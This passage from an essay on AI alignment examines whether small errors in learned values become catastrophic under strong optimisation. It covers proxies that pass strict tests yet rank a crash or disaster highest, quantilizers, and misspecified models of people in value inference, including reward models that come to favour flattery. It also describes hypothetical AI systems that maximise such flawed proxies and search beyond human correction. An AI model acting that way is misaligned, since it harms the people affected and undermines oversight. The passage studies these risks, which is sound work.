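where k is the curvature, which shows how much people care about that direction. A displacement of 0.1 costs 0.00005 if k is 0.01 and 0.5 if k is 100, which is 10,000 times as much. If physical or political limits allow an AI to move the world only in directions with low curvature, its errors do little harm. Wentworth warned that the model has many problems. An obvious one is that the approximation holds only close to x*.

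The ranking reverses if one fixes the error in the objective instead of the displacement. Suppose the AI maximises −½kδ² + cδ, where the extra term cδ is the mistake. It stops at δ = c/k, and the loss in true value is

½k(c/k)² = c²/(2k)

With c = 0.1, the loss is 0.5 when k is 0.01 and 0.00005 when k is 100. The larger loss is now in the direction that people hardly care about, because little in the objective stops the AI from moving a long way along it. The displacement in that direction would be 10, which may lie well outside the region where the approximation is valid. This supports Turner's point, since the same curvature makes value look fragile or robust depending on which error is held constant.

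### Proxies that pass a strict test

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines how much protection a test gives by comparing an AI's values with human values before release. They call a value function that passes the test a proxy. A proxy is catastrophic if optimising it without limit drives human value to its lowest possible level.

One of their examples is an AI that controls two railway switches as two trains approach. People give the four possible settings values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last setting causes a crash. A proxy could match people's values for the first three and give the crash a value of 1. It would be correct for 75% of the settings, but an AI that maximised it would crash the trains. With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 settings, so a proxy could match people's values for more than 99.9999% of them and still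 give a crash the highest value. In general, if people give every state less than the maximum value, a test that allows a proxy to be wrong about even one state can let through a catastrophic proxy.

Cross and colleagues prove a similar result for a continuous world. The test requires that the proxy seldom differ from human values by more than a small amount. However strictly "seldom" and "small" are defined, short of zero, some catastrophic proxy will pass. One example copies human values almost everywhere but has a very narrow spike at the worst state. If the spike occupied a millionth of the tested space, 1,000 random test points would all miss it 99.9% of the time.

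The theorem shows that such proxies exist but does not show that training is likely to find one. Cross and colleagues say that the proxy they construct is not particularly natural, and they expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. The probability is hard to estimate because, if one assumes that training favours simple functions, one can make the answer as high or low as one likes by changing the language used to measure simplicity. Grace can therefore accept the theorem and still expect learned values to be good enough.

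A stronger guarantee, that the proxy never differs from true value by more than ε in any state, would rule out the disaster. The state that the proxy ranks highest could then be at most 2ε worse than the truly best one, because the proxy can overrate the first by at most ε and underrate the second by at most ε. With ε = 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, an AI that maximised the proxy would lose at most 0.02. In *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?* (2026), an informal summary of the work, Winter Cross accepts that such a condition excludes the worst proxies but doubts that anyone could guarantee it, because a tiny spike anywhere would violate it. Small errors are therefore compatible with strong optimisation if they stay small in states nobody has tested.

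Including every human value in the objective isn't enough either. Cross and colleagues consider a restaurant AI whose objective includes both the number of meals it serves and the satisfaction of its customers. With a limited budget, more meals mean worse ingredients. Some proxies that always score more of each as better would still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals, but only if the exchange rate between the two is wrong enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's content system lost only about one point in 20 when two of its four attributes had half their proper weight.

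Cross and colleagues recommend research on systems that optimise less, such as quantilizers. A quantilizer ranks the options an ordinary system might choose and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q, so it is at most 1/q times as likely as the ordinary system to choose any given option. If the ordinary system would choose the spike once in a million decisions and q is 1%, the quantilizer chooses it at most once in 10,000, whereas a maximiser, which takes the highest-scoring option, always chooses it. The protection weakens with use, since 10,000 independent decisions at that rate would include at least one disaster about 63% of the time.

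### Inferring values with a wrong model of people

The faces analogy also relies on examples that show the thing to be learned, as photographs show faces. But records of human behaviour show choices, which depend on habits, mistakes and temptation as well as values. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, therefore needs a model of how people turn values into choices. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans argued in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that a wrong model can lead to wrong values, even if it predicts the observed behaviour well.

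Suppose someone wants to eat salad but gives in and eats cake on 70% of evenings. A common model assumes that people choose an option with probability proportional to exp(R), where R is its value to them. It infers that

R(cake) − R(salad) = log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85

so the person values cake more. Observing another thousand evenings would make this figure more precise but no more correct. The model would correctly predict that the person will usually eat cake, and an AI that used it to stock the fridge would buy cake.

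A better model might add a term b for temptation, which makes the difference in value 0.85 − b. If b is 2, the person values salad more. But the person would eat cake on 70% of evenings whatever b is, so these data cannot determine b. Cross and colleagues cite a more general result, which Armstrong and Mindermann published in 2018, that nobody can deduce the preferences of irrational agents from their behaviour alone. Inferring those preferences also requires an assumption about how people make mistakes, which has to come from another source.

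This is an error in the model class, so more data cannot fix it. Reward models for chatbots are often built on a similar assumption, that the better an answer is, the more likely raters are to choose it. If raters like flattery, the model scores flattering answers as better.

Researchers disagree about how much harm a slightly wrong model does. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate analysed the standard models of behaviour mathematically and concluded that very mild errors in them can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan likewise proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small bias in behaviour can cause an arbitrarily large error if the bias is designed to do so. But they also found that, under conditions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model, so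 improving the model reliably improves the inferred values. This result applies only if real human biases meet those conditions, and people's biases are not random, since advertisers and others work to exploit them.

### The premises each side needs

The best general argument Carlsmith has seen for Yudkowsky's broader claim is called extremal Goodhart. A slightly wrong measure of value usually agrees with the right one about ordinary outcomes, but the agreement may break down completely in the far larger set of outcomes that a powerful optimiser searches. If it does, ranking best by the wrong measure would be no evidence of an outcome's true value, so one should expect that outcome to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter. Carlsmith does not consider the argument airtight, because it doesn't explain when or why the agreement breaks down.

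Carlsmith also points out that the argument is not restricted to AI, since people's values differ too. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition of a perfect experience, or with bliss inside a simulation, both of which Yudkowsky considers worthless. Moral theories that agree about stealing from the poor can recommend very different futures when taken to extremes. If any difference in values is fatal under strong optimisation, nobody should trust anyone else with the future, or even themselves after a book has slightly changed their mind, though Yudkowsky does not go that far. Carlsmith regards the idea that people would agree after enough reflection as a convenient assumption that nobody has yet defended. If something does prevent disaster between people with different values, it might also do so between people and some AI systems.

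One candidate is diminishing returns. Suppose an AI controls all resources and gives a weight of 99% to its own projects and 1% to human welfare. If both increase in proportion to the resources they receive, the AI gives people nothing, because every unit is worth 99 times as much elsewhere. If human welfare instead increases with the logarithm of people's share s, the AI maximises

0.99(1 − s) + 0.01 log s

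and gives them about 1% of everything. For a civilisation that could reach other galaxies, this might be more than people could ever have used on Earth. The same small weight on human welfare therefore leads to extinction or to great wealth, depending on the shape of the value function.

A small error can destroy nearly all value only if the AI's values are badly wrong in some state it can reach, it searches hard enough to find that state, and people cannot correct it in time. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to meet all three conditions. Grace needs only one to fail, but the portraits are evidence only about the first. They show that learned models can be accurate on examples like those in their training data. To rely on that accuracy, she would also have to show either that it extends to states unlike the training data or that the AI will not search for states where its values are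 wrong.
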